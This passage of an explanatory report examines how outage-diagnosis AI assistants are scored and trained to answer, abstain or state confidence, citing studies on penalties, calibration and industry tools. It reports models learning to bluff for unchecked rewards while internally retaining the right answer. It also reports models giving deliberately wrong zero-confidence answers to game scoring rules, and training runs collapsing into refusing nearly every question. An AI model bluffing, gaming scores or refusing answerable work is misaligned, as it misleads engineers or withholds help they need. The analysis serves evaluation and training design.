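| Tickets closed within a day | 67 | 73 |
| Wrong causes | 6 | 21 |
| Selective risk | 10% | 23% |

An operator who tracks only the first three results sees all three improve. Measuring the other two requires comparing the assistant's answers with the causes engineers eventually found.

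Answer rate is the simplest of these measures and the easiest to misread, because it rises whether an assistant becomes more skilful or just less careful. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama's answer rate on CRAG rose to almost 100% both with and without documents, but its errors fell in one case and rose in the other.

User ratings have a different weakness because an engineer who rates a reply as soon as it arrives usually doesn't yet know whether it is right. A high rating can therefore show that an explanation was clear and welcome without showing that it was correct. In earlier experiments, people who received no feedback failed to recognise an adviser who was consistently wrong. The wording of a reply gives little help. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models answered 471 questions that lacked necessary context, and they mentioned an assumption or the missing context first in only 27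 of those answers.

Resolved tickets seem closer to the truth, since a failed repair should keep a ticket open, but they can still record the wrong cause. A service may recover because traffic falls or an engineer restores an earlier version. In the invented example, tickets with a wrong cause close more often than tickets with no cause because the engineer has something to enter in the cause field. Whether real teams behave this way is an open question that an operator could check in its own records.

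Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran an experiment that resembles this problem. They asked models whether a program was correct. A model could report a bug and give an input that made the program fail, which the researchers' software could check. Or it could declare the program correct, which earned a reward without any check, even when the program was faulty.

If the unchecked reply earns a reward of *b*, and a bug report earns *r* only if it passes the check, which happens with probability *p*, then reporting the bug earns more on average when *pr* is greater than *b*. This comparison predicted the results fairly well. Across tests in logic, programming and maths, the model ended up almost always choosing the unchecked reply in most runs where *pr* was well below *b*, and in no run where *pr* exceeded *b*. In one of the logic tests, the researchers could still read the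 right answer from the model's internal state after it had stopped giving that answer, so it had learned to bluff without losing the information.

For a company that counts resolved tickets, *b* is the value of a closed ticket whose cause nobody checked, and *r* is the value of one whose cause engineers confirmed. If the company counts both equally, bluffing scores higher unless the assistant is always right when it offers a cause that engineers can check. If it is right half of the time, a confirmed cause would have to count more than twice as much as an unchecked one for bluffing to score lower. Setting *r* too high caused the opposite error in the experiment. When *pr* was three times *b*, two programming models called about half of the correct programs faulty. The experiment used small models and simple tasks, so these numbers show the direction of the incentive but don't provide a formula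 for a product.

### Why an operator may still want more answers

An operator can have good reasons to raise coverage. A missed diagnosis also adds to downtime, although nobody records it as an error. In the invented example, the assistant named 15 more right causes after the change. If engineers can check each suggestion quickly and reliably, so that λ is 0.07, the penalised score rises from about 54 to 68. At λ = 1 it stays at 48, and at λ = 3 it falls from 36 to 6. The change can therefore be sensible for a tool that suggests files to inspect and harmful for one whose advice engineers follow without checking.

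Answers also show the operator how good the assistant is on a given kind of fault, once engineers confirm or reject the cause it named. An abstention provides no such test. Without a coverage target, an assistant could keep a very low error rate by declining every difficult outage. It would then be no help in the cases where engineers most need it, and they may stop consulting it.

These reasons support giving more hypotheses, but they don't require the assistant to present them as established causes. An operator who counts only definite answers gives the assistant no credit for "check whether the file has grown", even when that is the most useful reply. If the operator also fine-tunes the assistant on its highest-rated conversations, the next version will pick up any preference users have for definite answers and produce more of them for users to rate. This last step is an inference, but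 if it happens, the increase in errors would be hard to notice, because each version would look slightly better than the last on every measure the operator tracks.

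## Can penalising errors in training make a system refuse too much?

Rewarding only right answers teaches a model to answer everything, so an obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers during training. Chow's rule gives the confidence threshold above which a rational agent should answer under such scoring. But training changes the model in small steps that each make well-rewarded behaviour slightly more likely, without the model calculating that threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions these steps lead to a model that refuses almost every question, including questions it would nearly always get right.

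Suppose λ is 4.5, so the answer threshold is 82%. Four fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right. The rest are easy, and it has a 95% chance on each of those. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of about 0.15 points per question across the whole set. Answering everything loses an average of 2.36 points per question, and refusing everything scores 0. Training can still take a model from answering everything to refusing everything and leave it there for thousands of steps.

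### How the gate closes

In the theory, the model first decides whether to answer, and this decision is the gate. Let *a* be the probability that it answers. A number *v* inside the model sets this probability through the formula *a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), so *a* approaches 0 as *v* falls but never reaches it. Developers usually add an anchor, which is a deduction for behaving differently from the original model, so that training for one goal doesn't ruin the model's other abilities. The strength of the anchor is β, and *v*₀ is the original value of *v*. For a question that the model has probability *p* of getting right, the push on *v* is

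*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p* − λ(1 − *p*) − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first part of the bracket, *p* − λ(1 − *p*), is the average score for answering. The last part is the anchor, which pulls the model back towards the original. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01%.

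The reward's push shrinks because the model learns the reward for answering only from the attempts in which it answers. The anchor's pull shrinks because a model that answers one question in a thousand behaves almost exactly like one that answers none, so answering even less often adds almost nothing to the deduction. Developers rely on the anchor to stop a model from drifting too far, but here its pull weakens as the model drifts.

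This shrinking factor can make a model refuse easy questions only if the same signal controls whether it answers both easy and hard ones. If each question had its own *v*, the bracket would be positive for the easy ones and their gates would stay open. In the example, there are four hard questions for every easy one, and each hard question pushes the shared gate towards closing more than four times as strongly as an easy one pushes it towards opening.

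Che and colleagues show that the collapse needs three conditions, and that removing any one of them prevents it in the kind of model they analyse:

- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's overall accuracy is below the answer threshold.
- The questions share an internal signal with a limited range, so a push from one question also moves the others.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

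The accuracy condition is easy to meet. In the first worked outage example, λ was 1.5 and the threshold was 60%, so an assistant that diagnosed half of its training incidents correctly would meet the condition. Developers often leave easy cases out of the training data because a model learns little from them, which makes the condition more likely to hold.

### Why the reward curve looks like progress

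Once the gate is nearly closed, training changes a fully shared *v* at a rate of roughly −*Da*, where *D* is the average loss from answering everything (2.36 in the example). Because *a* is then close to e^*v*, 1/*a* grows at the constant rate *D*, so ten times as much training makes answers about ten times rarer. The average reward is also about −*Da*, so it approaches zero at the same pace.

A developer watching that average would see it improve quickly and then more slowly, as in many successful training runs. But the best policy in the example earns 0.15, so if the average levels off at zero, training has not found that policy.

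The model can eventually stop refusing every question by learning to separate easy questions from hard ones, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation it needs. A stronger anchor could prevent total refusal from the start. But in one set of calculations, the anchor's strength, β, would have needed to exceed 0.139 for a model that originally answered 80% of questions and 0.041 for one that answered 99.9%. Typical values run from 0.001 to 0.05. A bonus for varied behaviour, another common safeguard, shrinks along with the reward.

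The deduction for drifting from the original model also depends on the direction of the comparison. The usual version measures how unlikely the new model's behaviour would be for the original model. The reverse measures how unlikely the original model's behaviour would be for the new one, and this deduction grows without limit as the new model's chance of answering approaches zero. The reverse version would keep the model answering occasionally, but developers don't normally use it.

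### How normalising rewards changes the penalty

The training algorithm GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. It usually subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. This makes large and small rewards comparable, but when few attempts give an answer, it also cancels the effect of the penalty size that the developer chose.

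In a group of eight attempts with seven refusals and one answer, at λ = 4.5, a right answer scores 0.875 points above the group's average and a wrong one scores 3.94 points below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.33 in the first case and 1.49 in the second, gives +2.65 and −2.65. The result is the same for any λ. A wrong answer therefore counts as much as a right one, as it would with λ = 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5.

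The model then learns to give some answers that the intended rule forbids. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should lose 0.65 points on average, but after normalisation, training encourages it. This stops once answers become common enough for the true penalty to matter again, at roughly one answer per group. So when the chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, group size determines how often the model answers, and λ has little influence.

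When all eight attempts are refusals, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Some developers discard such groups and generate new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't fix the collapse, because each training step becomes more effective but needs more attempts, and the two effects cancel out.

### Two models that stopped answering

Che and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four fifths of the training questions, and at least 90% of the time on the rest. It had to use its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. The researchers used a training algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation could not have caused a collapse.

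They then measured the probability of answering on 500 easy questions they had kept out of training. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, and to 0.002% or less by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

The collapse came from the reward signal on the hard questions. When the researchers repeated the training with the same random choices but without that signal, the median on the easy questions stayed at 100%. By the end of the original runs, the reward signal was exactly zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the anchor's pull was less than a billionth.

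The larger model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse. Within ten steps it too had almost stopped answering, and for some 6,000 steps it answered about one easy question in 10,000. It began answering again between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median answer rate returned to 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so it was still refusing many questions it could answer. This was a single run, so the timing may not be typical.

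### Moving the penalty out of training

To prevent excessive refusal, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. When the system is in use, a separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Because the model has no option to refuse in training, penalising its errors cannot teach it to refuse too much.

The training reward combines a fixed amount for a right answer with a proper scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence. Without the fixed amount, a model could score well by being reliably wrong. Under the scoring rule in the experiments, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if the model states 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 1. The experiments also give a right answer 2 more points, which raises the average for the honest attempt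 to 1.39, well above the 1 for the deliberately wrong answer.

With this reward, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, again in a single run. In these experiments, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

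Wu and colleagues tested both approaches on mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They first put a random threshold *t* in each question, deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer and gave 0 for a refusal. The model did not adjust to the stated threshold. It refused too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often got fewer questions right than a model trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers attribute this to noise from the constantly changing thresholds. Half of the penalties were above 1 and a tenth were above 9, which would also push a model that couldn't tell them apart towards refusing at every threshold.

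They then had the model state its confidence after every answer and rewarded it with a proper scoring rule combined with credit for right answers. On a set of 100 very hard problems, it got 39.5% right when it had to answer everything, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. When answers with a stated confidence below 50% were withheld, it either gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one in 21.8% of cases, compared with 61.2% for the ordinarily trained model. Users can change the share of cases the model answers by adjusting this threshold, without retraining the model.

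### Penalties that worked

Other researchers have kept refusal as an action and avoided a collapse. Wei and colleagues almost eliminated abstention when they used a right-or-wrong reward. They also trained the same models with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule with λ = 1. They used a weak anchor.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent that searches Wikipedia before it answers or refuses. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an agent trained without credit for refusing got that question right and γ is what they call the "courage" factor. If p is 30%, a refusal earns about 0.21 with γ at 0.2 and 0.70 with γ at 1. The credit for refusing fell if the agent refused more often than expected across a batch of questions, which discouraged it from refusing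 too much.

The table compares Wei and colleagues' models before and after training. For the search agent, it compares a version trained without credit for refusing and one trained with γ set to 0.2. Both versions had first learned from 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
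| Qwen, with documents | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Llama, no documents | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Qwen, no documents | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | 21.3% → 66.4% |
| Search agent | 55.2% → 52.9% | 43.6% → 27.9% | 1.2% → 19.2% |

Errors fell by a third or more in every row. Right answers became more common for both models with documents and less common in the other three rows. Qwen without documents had the largest drop in right answers, but it lost only 5.7 per 100 questions while giving 39.4 fewer wrong ones. Its abstentions also seem appropriate, because a model that answered everything on this test was right only 35% of the time, so a rule with a 50% threshold should make it refuse often.

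Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it gives the best balance of accuracy and precision on a measure of their own. That setting encourages the agent to answer whenever its chance of being right is above about 25%, which corresponds to a λ of a third. If a wrong answer loses as much credit as a right answer gains, γ = 1 does better than γ = 0.2, with 45.8% right and about 16% wrong. A fixed credit of 0.6 for every refusal does equally well at that penalty, with 43.8% right and about 14% wrong. A credit that varies with the question therefore has a clear advantage only when the penalty for errors is small.

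### Why these systems did not collapse

Che and colleagues offer three explanations for successes like Wei and colleagues'. First, the penalty was λ = 1, at which normalisation changes nothing. Second, the training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them earned points overall, especially with documents to consult. Third, where answering everything would have lost points, a rising average reward could be an early sign of the collapse.

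The published figures only partly support these explanations. With documents, a Llama model that answered nearly everything was right about 60% of the time, so the accuracy condition probably did not hold. Without documents, accuracy was 43% for Llama and 35% for Qwen, both below the 50% threshold, yet after training the models answered 55% and 34% of the questions, respectively. Their scores at λ = 1 rose from −4.4 to 22.4 for Llama and from −17.4 to 16.2 for Qwen, well above the zero that a model would score by refusing every question.

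Heavier penalties did not necessarily cause a collapse either. One variant tested by Wei and colleagues gave half a point for each abstention, equivalent to λ = 3 and a threshold of 75%. Llama, when given documents, abstained on 33.7% of questions in this variant, although answering everything would have lost points. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed credit of 0.8 for abstaining, equivalent to λ = 4. Their agent refused 44% of questions after about 90 training steps, whereas the models in Che and colleagues' experiments had collapsed within ten.

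The timing of the decision may explain the difference. Che and colleagues made their models choose in the first token, before any reasoning. The successful systems reasoned or searched first, so their decision could depend on what they had found for each question, and the pressure to refuse hard questions may have affected easy ones less. This is an inference, but it agrees with the theory, which requires questions to share a signal. Che and colleagues say they have not tested refusals without a fixed decision point. An outage assistant that reads the logs before deciding is more like the search agent, so it may be less likely to refuse too much.

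### Collapses in the same experiments

Even so, small changes to these successful methods made systems refuse almost every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained the search agent without first showing it successful searches, a fixed credit of just 0.05 for refusing made it refuse 99.9% of questions. Without that credit, the same agent learned to answer 49% of questions correctly.

A credit of 0.05 for refusing should favour refusal only on questions the agent has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues say the collapse happened because refusing is much easier than a long search. Normalisation may also have contributed. If half of a group's attempts are wrong and half are refusals, dividing by the standard deviation gives every refusal a value of +1, whether the credit is 0.05 or 0.9. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search would produce many such groups.

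Faulty grading can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues used a simple set of rules instead of a language model to mark the answers, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such rules may reject a right answer because of its wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the grader marks only two thirds of its right answers as correct, its apparent accuracy is 40%, and at λ = 1 answering everything seems to lose points. In outage response, a grader that compares an assistant's words with the engineers' report could also reject right answers because of their wording.

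A model can also learn to refuse too much even when training does not penalise errors. For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to say "I don't know" to factual questions that it had failed in all of 256 attempts. The model then abstained on 91% of school maths problems, which this training did not cover, and its share of right answers fell from 83% to 2%. The version trained with the three-valued reward got 85% right and abstained on 3%.

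Adding unanswerable questions to the training data also had unpredictable effects. It restored caution in most of the maths models in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. When Zhang and colleagues made 30% of the questions unanswerable, the agent that had not seen successful searches refused 52% of the test questions, and its share of right answers fell from 47% to 31%. The agent that had seen successful searches refused only 2%. A judged reward also made the small model trained on Nautil almost stop closing cases.

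### What a developer should log

Average reward can't show whether a model has learned when to abstain or has stopped answering altogether. The table lists measurements that can. Che and colleagues recorded most of them in their experiments.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Answer rate, separately for easy and hard questions | It falls on questions that the model reliably gets right |
| Accuracy when the model is forced to answer | It stays high while the answer rate falls |
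| Share of groups in which every attempt is a refusal | It approaches 100% |
| Strength of the reward signal and of the anchor's pull | Both approach zero |
| Average reward, compared with the score for answering only the easy questions | It levels off at zero, below that score |

The first two measurements work best together. If both the answer rate and the forced accuracy fall, the model may have become worse at the task and be right to refuse. If only the answer rate falls, it is withholding answers it could give. For an outage assistant, the easy questions could be past incidents that were kept out of the training data and that it diagnosed correctly nearly every time before training.

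The share of groups with only refusals is the easiest measure to record, because the algorithm already has the scores. At an answer rate of 0.1%, about 99% of groups of eight contain no answer. A developer can also log how much of the reward's push the anchor cancels. In Che and colleagues' main simulation, this was never more than 1%, so an anchor with a similar figure is unlikely to stop the drift.

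These checks have to start with the first training step. The smaller model had stopped answering easy questions by step ten, so a developer who first checked at step 100 would have found it refusing almost every question while its reward was still improving.

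## Is a stated confidence better than a refusal?

Che and colleagues' repair for excessive refusal is to have the model always answer and let a separate rule withhold the weaker answers. This separation is also useful beyond training, because an assistant that attaches a probability to its best hypothesis doesn't need to know how much harm an error would do. Suppose it is 40% sure that an oversized file is crashing the servers. An engineer who can check the file's size in two minutes should hear this, because the answer threshold for such a claim was only about 6%. If the engineer would have to act without a quick check, the threshold was 60%, and the hypothesis should be ignored. An assistant that can only answer or abstain has to treat both engineers alike, and if it abstains, the one who could have checked the file loses a useful lead.

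The operator can also apply the threshold in software. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a team that uses an agent to review code and automatically blocks a change when the agent reports a problem with more than 85% confidence. Both arrangements depend on the probabilities being roughly right, so an evaluator needs a way to score them.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the usual method in 1950 for forecasts. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *Y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One version of the Brier score is

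1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99 if right and 0.19 if wrong. Suppose an assistant's diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. If the assistant reports 60% confidence, it scores 0.84 when right and 0.64 when wrong, so its expected score is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it exaggerates and reports 100%, it scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, which lowers its expected score to 0.60.

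The squaring is essential. If the score were 1 minus the plain difference between *Y* and *c*, reporting 0.6 would average 0.52 and reporting 1.0 would average 0.60, so exaggerating would pay. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the sincere one. For a true chance *p*, the expected Brier score is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

and only the last term depends on the stated confidence. It is smallest when *c* equals *p*.

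The score also favours an assistant that states higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares a code reviewer that states 70% confidence every time with one that states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the constant reviewer is perfectly calibrated but averages a score of 0.79, while the other averages 0.97.

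### Rewarding confidence in training

A model rewarded on the Brier score can learn to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, because these earn full marks. Che and colleagues guarded against this flaw. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model rewarded on the Brier score alone got 0.13% of its test questions right, but its calibration error was less than one percentage point.

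Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a right answer to the squared-error penalty on stated confidence, so the reward is *Y* − (*Y* − *c*)². A right answer (*Y* = 1) given with confidence *c* scores 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one (*Y* = 0) scores −*c*². A model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

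This reward is closely related to the error penalty. In a hypothetical large group of readers, answer thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each reader acts on an answer only if its stated confidence is above their threshold *t*. For each reader, a right answer is worth 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, the same ratio as 1 to −λ. The average over all the readers is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. Training on that reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold, rather than only the one set by a fixed penalty.

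Some proper scoring rules can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score, another common one, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, right or wrong. If a right answer also earns one point, an honest answer with 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores better than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded rule, whose scores can't fall without limit, avoids this problem if the point for a right answer has enough weight.

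The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked evidence, as an investigator may lack a log. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged each band's gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers.

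In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on three models that they trained on mathematics. The table compares training on correctness alone with training on the combined reward. Calibration errors are in percentage points, and the unfamiliar tasks are kinds that the training did not cover.

| Study and model | Accuracy on familiar tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
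|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 | 46 → 21 |
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 | 49 → 25 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% → 54.8% | 40 → 22 | 50 → 20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% → 66.0% | 32 → 16 | 48 → 22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% → 52.1% | 35 → 29 | 53 → 28 |

Calibration improved in every row, usually with little loss of accuracy, but the Llama model gave 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training for accuracy reinforces the attempts that are more often right. These tend to be the more confident ones, so the training also raises confidence. This conflicts with calibrating an overconfident model, which requires lowering its confidence.

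Training with the combined reward improved calibration more than asking the model to analyse its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model for this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 9 points even when it skipped the analysis.

The last column matters most for outages. If an assistant states 75% and overstates by 20 points, its real chance of being right is 55%, below the 60% threshold for a claim without a quick check. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and deducts points when confident reasoning leads to a wrong answer. It reduced the error on unfamiliar tasks to between 16 and 19 points and recovered more than half of the accuracy that the Llama model had lost. The remaining error is still too large to reliably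 distinguish a 55% chance of being right from a 65% chance, as the threshold requires.

Damani and colleagues also found that a model may give high confidence to several answers that can't all be true. When they asked the same question repeatedly and added up the model's confidence in each different answer, the total stayed near 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tasks. A diagnostic assistant might, for example, attribute an outage to an attack with 80% confidence on one run and to a bad file with 80% confidence on the next.

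### Where the remaining doubt goes

A single probability also leaves out what the assistant thinks if its best hypothesis is wrong. In Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, the score depends on all the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score is

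(P(right) − P(wrong)) × (1 − P("I don't know")).

The score runs from −1 for certainty in a wrong answer to 1 for certainty in the right one. A model that puts all its confidence on "I don't know" gets 0. In Burns's example, option C is right and two models each give it 40%.

| Model | A | B | C (right) | D | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt mostly on wrong answers | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
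| Doubt mostly on "I don't know" | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | +0.12 |

The upper model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 ≈ −0.19, and the lower one scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 ≈ 0.12. Ordinary accuracy would score them the same, because both rank C first. The difference matters to a responder because the upper model gives high probability to two wrong answers, while the lower one mostly lacks evidence.

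Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half of them, every model had a negative average score. The best average was 0.19, for a Llama model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which it was 67.8% accurate. The model therefore gave substantial probability to wrong options on many of the questions it got right.

The score is useful for describing a model but is a poor training target. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that a bad file caused an outage and a 40% chance that an attack did. If it reports those numbers, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it puts 100% on the bad file, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. When its most likely answer has less than a 50% chance, it gets the highest expected score by putting 100% on "I don't know". A model that maximised this score would therefore follow the yes-or-no rule at λ = 1 and give no useful probabilities.

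Burns chose this design on the grounds that the test questions have fixed answers, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is right. But as Damani and colleagues point out, a predictor with limited information can be unsure about a settled fact. An engineer who hears "60%" needs to know how often such claims are right, and only a proper scoring rule encourages an assistant to report that rate truthfully. The score also needs a fixed list of options, and an outage doesn't come with one.

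### Confidence in tools for engineers

Microsoft researchers were working on confidence for open-ended diagnoses by 2023. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, started from the problem that GPT-4 named the right cause in only 43% of cloud incidents and that its wrong causes looked just as plausible. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. The model blamed outdated firmware and recommended upgrading it, but the real fault was in how the operating system assigned processors to groups. PACE-LM estimates the chance that such a proposal is right in four steps:

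1. It retrieves similar past incidents and their known causes, about 15 on average, from a collection of some 98,000.
2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents give enough grounds to judge the new one, and answers yes or no after each. The share of yes answers is the evidence score.
3. GPT-4 compares the proposed cause with the past incidents and rates how true, well supported and informative it is. The average over several attempts is the cause score.
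4. A program converts the two scores into a confidence, using the conversion that gave the lowest calibration error on 2,000 other incidents.

For causes that GPT-4 proposed, the calibration error was 8.2 points when the researchers fitted both the cause score and the evidence score. It was 15.7 points when they fitted only the cause score, and 26.1 when they used the cause score without fitting it. The evidence score helped because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones when the past incidents offered little guidance. The method worked about as well for causes from two older models.

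A low calibration error doesn't show that the confidence is informative, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. An assistant that gave every GPT-4 diagnosis a confidence of 43% would have a calibration error below 8.2 points, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. GPT-4 also judged which causes were right, by comparing them with the engineers' accounts. Human labellers provided a more convincing check, judging 86% of the diagnoses with a confidence of 80% or more to be clearly or very similar to the true cause. The researchers presented a later version, *LM-PACE* (2024), at a software engineering conference.

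Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system in which the operator applies the confidence threshold. When an investigation opens, a program narrows thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred. A small language model then examines up to 20 at a time and picks five from each group, repeating this until only five remain. In tests on past investigations, the final five included the responsible change 42% of the time. The company withholds low-confidence answers, "sacrificing reach in favor of precision", but doesn't report the threshold or the share of answers it withholds.

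Suppose engineers need two minutes to inspect each change, and finding the right one saves 30 minutes. Reading a list of five takes ten minutes, so a list is worth showing only if its chance of containing the right change is above a threshold of one in three. If 42% of lists contain it, showing every list would save less than three minutes per list on average. Withholding lists below the threshold would save more, provided that the stated confidence distinguishes them.

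A newer agent at Meta shows more of its uncertainty. In *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, Mitra (2026) describes an incident in which the agent blamed a configuration change with "85% confidence" because errors had begun to rise five minutes after the change. The agent's first hypothesis is right about 40% of the time, so it would be overconfident if it usually stated 85%. Mitra doesn't report how often the agent is right when it states 85%.

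Engineers learned to ignore an early version of Meta's agent that made confident recommendations on incomplete evidence. Meta then required the agent to link every conclusion to a data query, and to stay silent if it couldn't. Mitra says this change transformed adoption, because engineers cared more about being able to verify the reasoning than about the agent being right every time. Over a year, the median time from detecting an incident to limiting its damage fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. This before-and-after comparison covers engineers and the agent working together, so it can't show how much the confidence figures contributed.

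*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and posts its diagnosis in the chat channel where engineers discuss an alert. In a prototype, the model's self-reported confidence was poorly calibrated and varied between runs on the same incident. The researchers replaced it with a label based on how many queries to the monitoring systems succeeded and how many other sources, such as troubleshooting guides, had relevant information.

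The new label is consistent, but it measures evidence collection, not the chance that a diagnosis is right. The researchers deliberately caused ten faults, and reviewers rated eight of the diagnoses as fully correct and two as partly correct. Under the published rules, both partly correct diagnoses earn "Very High" because every query succeeded, while three fully correct ones earn only "High" because some queries failed. Ten cases are too few to establish how the label performs in general, but they show why a team shouldn't read it as a probability.

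### Rare incidents and tired readers

An operator can correct a miscalibrated confidence by comparing past claims with what engineers later found. If claims made with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the software can display 60% instead. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) identifies two limits. The correction usually needs cases with known outcomes from the setting where people use the system, and these may be missing when conditions change. It also can't add information that the original score lacks.

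Suppose an assistant states 70% confidence for every diagnosis, but is right 90% of the time on familiar faults and 50% on new ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the assistant is perfectly calibrated, and adjusting the 70% would not separate them. With a 60% threshold, it would still show a team every diagnosis of a new fault, and half of those would be wrong. Refusals based on the same confidence would have the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer them. PACE-LM's evidence score partly addresses the problem, because it can fall when no past incident resembles the current one.

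Stated confidence is hard to check even for familiar faults, because a team sees too few incidents. If the assistant stated 80% in 25 incidents, chance alone could move the observed success rate by about 16 points in either direction. With 100 incidents, the margin is still about 8 points. The busiest engineer Senja and colleagues interviewed handled about 30 incidents a month, and the assistant would state 80% in only some of them. A team may therefore need many months to check one confidence band, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

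A stated confidence also helps only if readers use it. Of the six engineers in those interviews, two found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One warned that if a high label appears too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Four found the message too dense for an active incident. These are opinions from one company, but they are consistent with the experiments in which readers made little use of hedged wording. Several engineers suggested that missing evidence should lower the label and that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports.

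Responders are less likely to overlook a confidence threshold if software enforces it. An operator could have the assistant show a claim at 40% confidence only as something to check, and never place a repair command beside it. This gives responders less freedom to weigh the stakes themselves, but it doesn't rely on a tired engineer to do the arithmetic.

### Shortlists and next checks

An assistant can also tell responders what to do about the uncertainty. In a hypothetical outage, there is a 45% chance that an oversized file is the cause, a 35% chance that it is an attack, and a 20% chance that it is something else. As in the earlier examples, naming the right cause saves 30 minutes, a reliable check takes two minutes, and following a wrong cause without checking it loses 45 minutes.

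| Reply | What the responder does | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| "The file is the cause" | Acts on it without checking | −11 |
| "I don't know" | Carries on as before | 0 |
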